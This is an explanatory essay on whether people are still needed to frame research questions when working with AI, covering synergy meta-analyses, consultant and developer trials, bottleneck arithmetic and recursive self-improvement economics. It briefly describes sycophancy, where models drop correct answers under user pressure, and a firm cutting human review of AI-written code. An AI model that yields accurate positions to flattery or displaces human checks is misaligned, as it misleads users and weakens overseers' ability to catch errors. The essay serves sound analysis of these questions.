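# Human-AI collaboration in research and analysis, and whether people are still needed to frame questions and change paradigms

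## The argument that people frame and AI carries out

In human-AI collaboration on research and analysis, people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems share the work. Examples range from a student asking a chatbot to summarise a paper to a laboratory in which software plans and runs the experiments. A common view is that AI speeds up research once somebody has posed the problem, but that people have to pose it, notice when they have posed it badly and argue for a better version. Those who hold this view tend to conclude that AI should work under close human direction. Others expect AI to take over research as a whole, including the choice of questions.

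### The stages of a piece of research

Scientific research and everyday analysis go through much the same stages. Somebody chooses a question, frames it, forms hypotheses, does the work, checks it and interprets the result. Framing a question means deciding exactly what to find out, which concepts to use and what would count as an answer.

A firm sells coffee machines at 600 euros each, usually 10,000 a quarter. This quarter's sales came to 4.8 million euros instead of 6 million, and the managing director asks an analyst why. The director has already chosen the question; he could have asked about costs or complaints. The analyst frames it by deciding that "sales" will mean revenue from machines sold and that the answer will be a list of causes with each one's share of the drop. Her hypotheses are that a rival cut its prices, that the web shop broke down for some days, or that an advertising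 campaign ended too early. Doing the work means pulling the order records and splitting them by region and product. She checks that the parts add up to the total and that no single odd region produces the pattern. Then she interprets the figures for the director, who wants to know how to respond.

Suppose no hypothesis fits. The analyst then finds in the records that the firm began renting out machines this quarter at 25 euros a month, that the accountants book rent under services, and that 2,000 customers rented instead of buying. As many customers as before took a machine home, and one who rents for three years pays 900 euros. The director was wrong to assume that the firm had lost customers. A better question is how much a customer is worth over the life of a machine. Reframing the question takes four acts: noticing that the old framing fails, proposing another, selecting the one worth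 pursuing, and defending it until there is enough evidence to judge it, which may be the hardest if the director still wants someone to blame.

Published lists of research stages do not always include framing as a separate stage. The research institute Epoch AI divides the work of developing AI into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, and framing falls somewhere between the first two. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies this scheme to the company's own staff. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the stage of the work separately from the state of the field. It borrows a distinction from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, between solving puzzles by accepted methods and the rarer episodes in which a field changes its basic concepts. A literature search, for example, mainly needs good coverage in a settled field, but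 when papers conflict it needs somebody to weigh the evidence and keep the disagreement visible.

This matters for any plan to give people the first stages and AI the rest. The coffee-machine analyst reframed her question partway through the work. If she had handed the records to software and read only its list of causes, she might never have come across the rentals.

### Language models and AI agents

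The AI systems in this debate are mostly language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next fragment and write by predicting one fragment after another. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism. The model represents each fragment as a point in a space of many dimensions and calculates how strongly every fragment in a passage bears on the others. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Many current models also work through intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that results in mid-2023 convinced him this training would scale.

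An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine or a programming environment, and takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Developers often combine several agents. Jimenez and colleagues outline one arrangement in which one agent proposes explanations, another looks for inconsistencies, a third tests predictions against data and a fourth coordinates the rest. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, Robin, an agent system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, searched the literature for a drug that might treat a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments to test it and analysed the data.

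In late November 2026 the strongest systems include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates it "High" for AI self-improvement on the company's own risk scale. How much such systems do without help depends heavily on the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in the company's own research, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours by October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring the training of a model and in 25% at writing the software that runs finished models. These are the company's own estimates, and its staff chose which tasks to hand over, so part of the rise may come from a change in their choices.

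### The argument in four premises

The case for the common view runs as follows.

1. AI amplifies work inside a given frame. Once somebody has settled the question and its concepts, AI does the remaining work faster or on a larger scale.
2. Current AI systems do not originate new frames.
3. Current AI systems give up positions under pressure. When a user objects, they tend to withdraw a correct answer although the user has offered no new reason.
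4. Research needs both of the abilities that premises 2 and 3 deny to AI: originating a frame, and holding to it while others resist.

People are therefore still needed in research, and current AI systems should have limited autonomy, deciding and doing only part of the work without human approval.

A case from astronomy illustrates premise 1. OpenAI's *Searching for distant planets with Astra* describes how two amateurs used Astra and OpenAI's coding agent Codex to look for planets in public data from NASA's Kepler and TESS space telescopes. They found candidates for professional astronomers to examine. The search required no new concept of a planet, because the agents were looking through a large amount of data for a known signal, the dip in a star's light when a planet passes in front of it.

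Premise 2 is harder to infer from practice, because scientists already use AI to help choose questions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who were exploring directions often asked it what to investigate, while those working on a specific research question usually supplied the idea and asked for refinement or criticism. OpenAI's summary of the study, also titled *Science at the Frontier*, reports that 68% used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. All three authors have OpenAI affiliations, and everyone in the sample had signed up for a ChatGPT plan. The figures also cover only what scientists asked for, so they do not show whether any of ChatGPT's suggestions amounted to a new frame.

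OpenAI's own researchers seem to delegate less of this. In its September post, OpenAI classified the text that its staff's agents produced and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. This is weak evidence for premise 2, because deciding what to study takes fewer words than writing a program, so planning would be a small share of the text whoever did it. The share also depends on what researchers chose to delegate, which may be less than what the agents could have done.

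Premise 3 concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy. It belongs in the argument because of the fourth act of reframing. If an agent had found the rentals in the coffee-machine records but dropped the point as soon as the director objected, the firm would not have benefited from the finding.

Premise 4 holds for research over the long run but fails for most single projects. Jimenez and colleagues, who defend the common view, grant that perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers extend or recombine what is already thinkable. If so, the argument shows that research needs people somewhere, but not that every project needs one. It also doesn't establish how many people research needs, since a single physicist with a new idea could keep thousands of agents busy for years.

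The step from the premises to the conclusion also has gaps. Premises 2 and 3 describe current systems, but "remain necessary" is a claim about the future, which no premise supports. The advice about autonomy needs a further premise, that a system lacking some ability should not work alone where that ability matters. Even then, the advice would not apply to tasks where the ability does not matter. For example, the coffee-machine firm could sensibly let an agent produce the monthly breakdown by region unsupervised, though the agent never reframes anything. The argument also assumes that the people in charge have the abilities AI lacks and will use them.

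### Who holds the view, and who expects automation

Jimenez and colleagues, most of them astrophysicists, give the fullest recent statement of premises 1, 2 and 4. They use the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term "adjacent possible" for the ideas already latent in existing knowledge. They argue that AI is superb at exploring these ideas, while scientists at their best create new spaces of possibility. Their own agent system, Denario, fits this description. It found the hidden symmetries that keep certain modified theories of gravity free of a known defect, but people had set the problem. They cite Newton, Maxwell and Einstein to support the claim about people. That support is thin, because it shows only that people made the great conceptual changes of the past, when they had no competition from machines.

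They also suggest that a person should explicitly authorise any physical experiment or irreversible intervention that an AI system initiates, and any release of an agent that can modify itself. The danger of these actions would justify the rule even if AI were very good at framing questions.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) draw a similar division from test results in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. They argue that AI systems have passed expert baselines on a growing set of well-specified tasks, while people keep a decisive advantage on genuinely novel problems and in knowing how far to trust their own answers. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute in London went further in his interview with Undark, calling science a shared human practice of interpretation and negotiation, of which a predictive model captures only a small slice. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon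 University, told the same magazine that people would keep a role, but that its size is unclear.

The opposite expectation dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing, quoted by Jimenez and colleagues, thought that once machine thinking had begun "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Its best-known current form is OpenAI's aim of building a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that Altman, the company's chief executive, announced this aim in October 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached its interim goal, an automated "research intern", and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes such a researcher as a system that could set its own research questions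 and run experiments with less human input.

OpenAI's target is less sweeping than it sounds, because its September post has the automated researcher working under human supervision. Altman and Pachocki have also written that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of the company's research "in tandem with our own researchers", and they give people a long-term role in deciding what is worth doing. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes this as a retreat from full autonomy. So even OpenAI, which has set a target date, expects to keep some version of the arrangement in which people frame the work and AI carries it out, at least as a policy.

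### Three meanings of "necessary"

Saying that people remain necessary for a step of research can mean that no AI system can do it, that AI currently does it worse or at greater cost than people, or that people ought to do it whatever AI can do. Jimenez and colleagues make all three kinds of claim in one essay. They write that no language model can replicate the sense of beauty that guides science, that models on their own currently fail to reason reliably for long, and that working out what a result means is a human responsibility.

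One clear success is enough to refute the claim that no AI can do a particular step of research. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language account of OpenAI's November post, describes a possible example. OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the core ideas behind the Astra models, but one researcher who works on the first phase of training said that an agent had suggested important ideas. This is one person's report, and an important idea is not necessarily a new frame. A better-documented case of reframing would refute the claim that AI can't do it, but AI might still do it worse than people. An agent that reframes well once in fifty attempts would be little help to an analyst who also had to read the other forty-nine.

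Whether AI does a step worse than people, or at greater cost, can change over time. OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and work that looks finished can need substantial correction. The agents are also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher's use of them came to $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. Another researcher in the Russian account thought his own sense of which ideas deserve attention was better than the agents', but was not at all sure this would last. If it doesn't last, and the price is right, it will be false both that AI can't do the step and that it does the step worse or at greater cost.

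The claim about what people ought to do would still hold even then. Altman and Pachocki call the automation of everything "unfulfilling" as well as "dangerous". Better safeguards could make it less dangerous, but no test score is evidence of whether people would find such a world worth living in. The claim also doesn't depend on AI being bad at anything. The board of the coffee-machine firm might accept that an agent picks better measures of success than any of the firm's managers and still want a manager to pick them, because shareholders can hold a manager accountable for the choice.

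## When a person with AI does better than either alone

An experimenter can test whether AI amplifies work inside a given frame by giving people a task, letting half of them use AI and comparing the scores. Many studies stop there, so they show whether the AI helped the people but not whether the people helped the AI. Anyone who thinks people remain necessary should want to know both, which requires a third condition in which the AI does the task alone.

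### Two differences in score

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give the two comparisons separate names. Augmentation occurs when a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy occurs when the two together do better than whichever of them is better alone. As differences in score:

- augmentation = score together − the person's score alone
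- synergy = score together − the higher of the two scores alone

In one of their examples, an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and participants who saw the AI's prediction 69%. Augmentation is 69 − 55 = 14 percentage points, and synergy is 69 − 73 = −4. The AI helped people a good deal, but a website trying to catch fake reviews would have done better using the AI alone.

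The same experimenters also had participants classify pictures of birds. People alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Augmentation and synergy are both 90 − 81 = 9 points, because people alone scored higher than the AI alone.

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. Participants who copied its verdict on every hotel review would have scored 73%, so overruling it lowered their accuracy overall. In the bird task, participants must have accepted the AI's answer mostly when it was right and they were wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which is plausible but untested. People and the AI may also have made mistakes on different birds, which would leave more to gain from combining their answers. On their own, participants scored 55% at telling fake reviews from genuine ones, little better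 than chance, so they had little to add however well they judged when to trust the AI.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled many such comparisons in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these reported 106 experiments. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes because many of them tested several conditions or used several measures.

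One experiment may score accuracy in per cent and another the quality of a summary on a seven-point scale. To put them on one scale, the meta-analysis uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary:

g = J × (average together − average of the baseline) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely participants' scores spread around the average. J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples exaggerating the difference; with 20 people in each group, it is about 0.98. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the combination scored about 2.3 points below the baseline. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

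On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, a gain called augmentation (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). But average synergy, which compares the combination with the better of the person or the AI alone, was negative.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between options or giving a number | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
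| Creating open-ended content | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last two rows matter most, because they show that combining helped where the person was stronger and hurt where the AI was. The AI was stronger in about two-thirds of the comparisons, which largely explains the negative average. With equal numbers of each kind, the average would have been near zero, at about −0.04. So the −0.23 average reflects which tasks researchers picked as much as the effect of collaboration. The pattern still counts against the common view, because every task on which AI overtakes people moves from the favourable row to the unfavourable one.

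The gain for creating content is uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero, although the difference from decision tasks is statistically significant. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release, lists summarising social media posts among the creative tasks where combinations often beat both parties. But in one experiment described in the paper, people who edited an AI's summary of a post scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for people who wrote their own.

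In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one, physical therapists gave feedback on particular features of a patient's case and an AI then made the assessment. The assessments were right 93% of the time, against 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), a model estimated whether it or a person was more likely to classify each picture correctly, and assigned the picture accordingly. Accuracy rose to 84%, from 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone, with the AI delegating to people rather than the usual reverse. Three experiments are too few to generalise from, and in the third, the summarising task, people did better alone.

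The search for these experiments ended three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, so they predate AI agents, models trained to reason in steps, and nearly all research on GPT-4 itself. Of the 370 effect sizes, 65 came from "Wizard of Oz" experiments, which only simulated an AI. Margondai and colleagues also warn that the results mostly describe simple classifiers and may not apply to collaboration with current systems.

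Average synergy rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023, which gave some reason to expect better from newer systems, though the interval for 2023 included zero. The rise doesn't seem to have lasted. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* for generative AI only, with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. Augmentation was 0.53 and synergy was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). Synergy was still −0.20 without outlying experiments.

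This update also has weaknesses. AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, and a second agent, built on a different company's model, checked another 30. The update included only peer-reviewed papers, which usually appear long after the experiment, so the sample probably contains few results from the newest models. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, so for over 90% of them, readers can't tell whether the person improved the AI's work or made it worse.

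In the 2026 figures, experiments that divided the work also showed higher synergy, which fits the therapists' result. But Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory, because those experiments may differ from the others in many other ways.

### Whether feedback changes the result

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (December 2025, revised August 2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analyse the same 74 studies and argue that the experiments may have given people no chance to become good partners. In the typical study, participants completed about 30 trials in a single session, with no practice, and never learned whether their answers were right. Someone who sorts hotel reviews for half an hour without learning the correct answers can't discover that the AI is better at it.

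Ten of the studies told participants the right answer, usually after every trial, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. Estimated synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The estimated difference was 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its predictions. Synergy was then 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Participants who see the correct answer after reading an explanation can learn which explanations to believe, but without feedback they may come to trust them all. This would account for why explanations made no significant difference on average in the original meta-analysis.

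This only partly answers the pessimistic reading. Just 24 effect sizes combine feedback with explanations, and the interval for their synergy runs from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others on the same task, so studies with feedback may have had higher synergy for other reasons. The effect kept the same direction when the re-analysis adjusted for each of the original meta-analysis's other factors, such as whether the person or the AI was better alone, but an experiment would be stronger evidence.

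Learning also has a limit. In three datasets with results for each trial, participants learned to follow an AI better than they were, provided they had informative signals. Somebody who learns to follow the AI every time ends up with the AI's score, so synergy rises from a negative number only to zero. To get above zero, the person has to know something the AI doesn't and recognise when it applies.

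The harder problem in research is getting the feedback. Berger and colleagues point out that late or noisy feedback obstructs learning. The coffee-machine analyst could find out within weeks whether an agent's sales forecasts were any good, but might need three years to find out whether it was right about the lifetime value of a customer who rents. By then the firm would be using a different agent. Feedback therefore helps most with the routine parts of analysis, which AI is also most likely to do well alone.

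### Consultants, developers and forecasters

Telling fake reviews from genuine ones is very different from professional analysis. The best-known experiment with professionals was run at the Boston Consulting Group in 2023 and published in a journal in March 2026. According to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

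One assignment was to develop and market a new product. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks than those without it, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. (The 40% gain in quality that people still quote comes from the 2023 working paper.) Consultants who had scored in the lower half on a preliminary test improved by 31%, and those in the upper half improved by 11%.

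The other assignment was a brand strategy case in which the spreadsheet suggested one answer and remarks in the interview notes pointed to another. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed the remarks in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its answer. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) adds that consultants with AI finished this case faster, and that graders rated their recommendations higher even though they were wrong more often.

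The brand case required something closer to noticing that a framing fails than any task in the meta-analysis did, because the consultants had to distrust the obvious reading of the numbers. GPT-4 failed at this in 2023, which is no evidence about current systems. But people may keep accepting plausible wrong analyses, because a stronger model's mistakes are likely to be harder to spot. Consultants who questioned or amended GPT-4's suggestions did better than those who accepted them, although they may have been better consultants to begin with.

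The experiment had no condition in which GPT-4 worked alone, so it measured augmentation (whether people do better with AI than without it) but not synergy (whether the combination does better than either alone). GPT-4 improved people's results on the product task and worsened them on the brand task. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on teamwork with professionals at Procter & Gamble, also had no AI-only condition. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. This suggests that AI can stand in for a colleague on such tasks, but it doesn't show what the remaining person contributed.

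The clearest evidence that people can misjudge whether AI helps them comes from software developers. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

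The original trial is no longer good evidence that AI slows experts down. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and those may be the tasks where it helps most. The original trial still shows how far experts' estimates of their own speed can be from the measured times, which is a reason to discount surveys in which researchers report how much time AI saves them. Even a measured saving on single tasks would not show that a whole field advances faster.

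Forecasting is a fairer test of judgement than most, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people answered six questions about future events with the help of an AI assistant. Those who used either of two assistants based on a leading model were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, whose weaker assistant gave no numerical predictions. Both assistants helped even though one had instructions to give overconfident advice and to neglect base rates, the frequency with which similar events have happened before. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from thinking a question through in conversation, which would hardly depend on the quality of the AI's answers.

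In 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people, for the first time. One season has few enough questions that luck could have played a part, and the result doesn't show whether a person working with the system would have beaten it. But if AI is becoming the stronger forecaster, then forecasting is becoming the kind of task on which the 2024 meta-analysis found that a person's involvement usually lowered the score. The people who could still improve the AI's forecasts would be those with information it lacks.

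### Who framed the task

A Metaculus question comes with a closing date and rules for deciding the answer. Somebody had to decide that the event was worth forecasting and write those rules, but the tournament doesn't score that work. The other experiments don't measure it either. Cabrera, Perer and Hong chose the hotel reviews and knew which were fake. The consultants' brand case had a correct answer before they started. METR's developers came closest to setting their own tasks, since they worked on real problems from their own projects, but they had to list the tasks before it was randomly decided whether they could use AI.

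Synergy is a difference between scores, so researchers must fix the task before they can score a person, an AI and the two together on it. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI can't do at all without the other. If people's main contribution is to pose problems that AI then solves, the meta-analysis would not have measured it.

Margondai and colleagues argue that because human-AI combinations have a poor record, people should move towards specifying tasks and checking results. The record suggests that people often add little by second-guessing a stronger AI on a task that is already defined. It contains almost no evidence that they would add more by specifying tasks, since participants seldom had the chance. The researchers on the *AutoAnalysis* project followed the arrangement that Margondai and colleagues recommend. They fixed the question, the criteria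 and the main analyses in advance, and agents did the rest. Nobody tried letting an agent decide what was worth asking about human-AI collaboration, so the project can't show that people were needed to decide it.

In a typical experiment of this kind, the coffee-machine analyst would have received the sales records and four possible causes of the drop, and she would have scored a point for picking the right one. The rentals would not have been among the four. To test framing, experimenters would have to give the records and the director's complaint, without any options, to analysts alone, to AI alone and to both together, and then have judges rate the questions each came up with. Even that would not be quite enough if the experimenters had planted the rentals in the records, because participants would only have to find a question the experimenters had already thought of.

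## Why faster tasks need not mean faster research

Even if AI greatly speeds up one task, the whole project may finish only a little sooner, because the other steps take as long as before. A step that limits the speed of the whole project is called a bottleneck. People who think research still needs humans usually think the bottleneck is framing the questions. That may be right for now, but the fact that people are the slowest part of a process doesn't show that the process needs them.

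### The bottleneck formula

Suppose the coffee-machine analyst needs ten working days to explain the drop in sales. She spends eight of them pulling records, splitting them and checking totals, and two deciding what to find out. If an agent does the eight days' work ten times as fast, that work takes 0.8 of a day. The whole project then takes 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 days, so it is 10 / 2.8 ≈ 3.6 times as fast.

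The same reasoning works for any project. Let the original time be 1. If a share a of the work goes k times as fast, that share now takes a/k, while the rest still takes 1 − a. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. For the analyst, a = 0.8 and k = 10, which gives 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6. As k grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1 / 0.2 = 5. With an agent 100 times as fast instead of ten, the speed-up is still only 4.8. With k still at 10, cutting the framing from two days to one would raise the speed-up to 10 / 1.8 ≈ 5.6, more than any extra speed on the other eight days could achieve.

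The analyst would also spend 71% of the project on framing, up from 20%, although she would be no better at it.

*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that puts AI agents into research at the national laboratories and aims to double scientific productivity within ten years. If doubling productivity means going twice as fast, then by the formula the agents have to take over work that now takes up at least half of research time, even if they do it instantly. If they are ten times as fast as people, the share rises to 56%.

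The share a is a share of time, so a count of tasks doesn't measure it, such as the 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI says its agents complete. The formula also assumes that the unaided part of the work takes as long as before. If faster work produces more results that people must check, the true speed-up is smaller than the formula predicts.

### When many attempts can replace a good one

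A less obvious assumption in the formula is that every project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, so the analyst frames the question once and works it through once. But when working it through takes 0.8 days instead of eight, she may do better to spend less time on each framing and try more of them.

Suppose a careful framing takes two days and has a 40% chance of being right, while a rough one takes half a day and has a 25% chance. These numbers are made up, and the calculation assumes that one attempt's success doesn't depend on another's. The table gives the number of attempts that fit into ten days and the chance that at least one is right.

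| | Careful framings | Rough framings |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 attempt, 40% | 1 attempt, 25% |
| With AI | 3 attempts, 78% | 7 attempts, 87% |
| With AI, plus two days to judge each result | 2 attempts, 64% | 3 attempts, 58% |

Without AI, she should frame the question carefully, but with AI, seven rough attempts beat three careful ones, so quantity has partly replaced judgement. Both rows assume that she recognises the right answer as soon as she sees it. If she needs two days to check each answer, careful framing is again the better choice. Framings from a single model may also resemble each other, which would make seven of them worth less than seven independent attempts.

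Economists would ask whether framing and execution are complements or substitutes. Having more of one complement makes the other more valuable, as with coffee machines and coffee beans, while substitutes can replace each other, as with two brands of beans. If framing and execution are complements, faster execution makes people who frame well more valuable, because without them the added capacity goes into answering the wrong question. If they are substitutes, a firm can try out roughly framed questions and needs its best framer less than before.

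So the same improvement in AI could make good framers either scarcer or less important. Which one happens in the analyst's case depends on how long it takes to judge a result. Making many attempts works well when a program can check an answer in seconds. A dispute over what a customer is worth over several years has no quick check, so someone who can tell a good framing from a bad one in advance saves a lot of time.

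### What happened to software

Nobody seems to have measured how far execution can replace framing in research. The closest data come from software development, which leaves detailed records and where developers adopted AI early. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They counted commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

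According to MIT Sloan's account of a paper by Demirer and colleagues, developers who used AI started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases than those who didn't. But across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps and no rise in total usage.

The bottleneck formula can turn these figures into a rough estimate. If coding is 2.8 times as fast and releases come 1.3 times as often, coding was about 36% of the work of making a release, and even instantaneous coding would increase releases by only about 56%. The estimate is rough because commits don't measure hours of work. Developers with AI may commit more changes of less value, in which case coding has sped up by less than 2.8 times.

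Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This number measures how readily one input replaces another. Zero means that the two go together in fixed proportions, as in the bottleneck formula, values below 1 mean complements, and values above 1 mean substitutes. A textbook formula for combining human effort H and AI effort A, with equal weights, shows how much it matters:

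output = (½H^r + ½A^r)^(1/r), where r = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity

If H stays at 1 and A rises from 1 to 10, output grows by only 26% when the elasticity is 0.25, and raising A further adds almost nothing. When the elasticity is 4, output rises to almost five times its starting level.

An elasticity of 0.25 supports the view that people still matter, but "human effort" in software covers far more than framing questions, including testing, reviewing, fixing what breaks and persuading people to install the result. App usage may be flat because people have only so many hours to spend on their phones and new apps mostly take users from old ones, rather than because of a bottleneck in production. Research papers compete for readers in much the same way.

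One firm's records show what can happen when human judgement is the bottleneck. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues review before it is accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers were each producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

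AI's contribution to this doubling is less certain. When He and colleagues compare each developer before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimate an increase of 46%. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI, give average effects of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The median request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas requests would have shrunk if developers had split their work to meet the target. But the records don't measure the value of the extra code, and the company didn't limit AI spending, so the researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound.

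Reviewing soon became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to review. Requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. The company then moved much of the reviewing to AI. The share of requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

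This makes it harder to argue that people are necessary because they are the bottleneck. Human judgement was the bottleneck here, and the firm dealt with that largely by using less of it. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, and they weren't unusually likely to follow an AI-authored request with a bug fix. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. A research group that stopped reading its agents' analyses closely might likewise see nothing wrong for a year or two. Still, the firm's experience suggests that managers under pressure will try to remove a human bottleneck before they know whether it was useful.

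### Whether AI research feeds on itself

Companies that build AI also use it to do their research, so better AI could speed up the work that produces the next AI. If this loop were strong enough, a slow step elsewhere might matter less, because AI would soon be good enough to take it over. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop would have to be. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without more researchers, chips or other outside inputs.

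Their condition is that three numbers, multiplied together, exceed 1. Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when an input changes by 1%:

- the return to research, which is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

They set the first number at 1, because the efficiency of training algorithms has roughly tripled each year while the people and computing power devoted to research have also roughly tripled. They set the third at 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale for comparing AI models. At that value, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to the index. Those seven points could sustain the pace on their own only if they made research about three times as productive, which would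 require a gain of at least 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which would make research a little less than twice as productive. The product of the three numbers is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6, so the loop adds to progress but can't keep it accelerating.

The 9% figure is the weakest part of the calculation, as the researchers say. It rests on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and METR's trial showed that developers can badly misjudge this. The 15% threshold is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year but efficiency isn't, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%. But Cunningham and colleagues think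 the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

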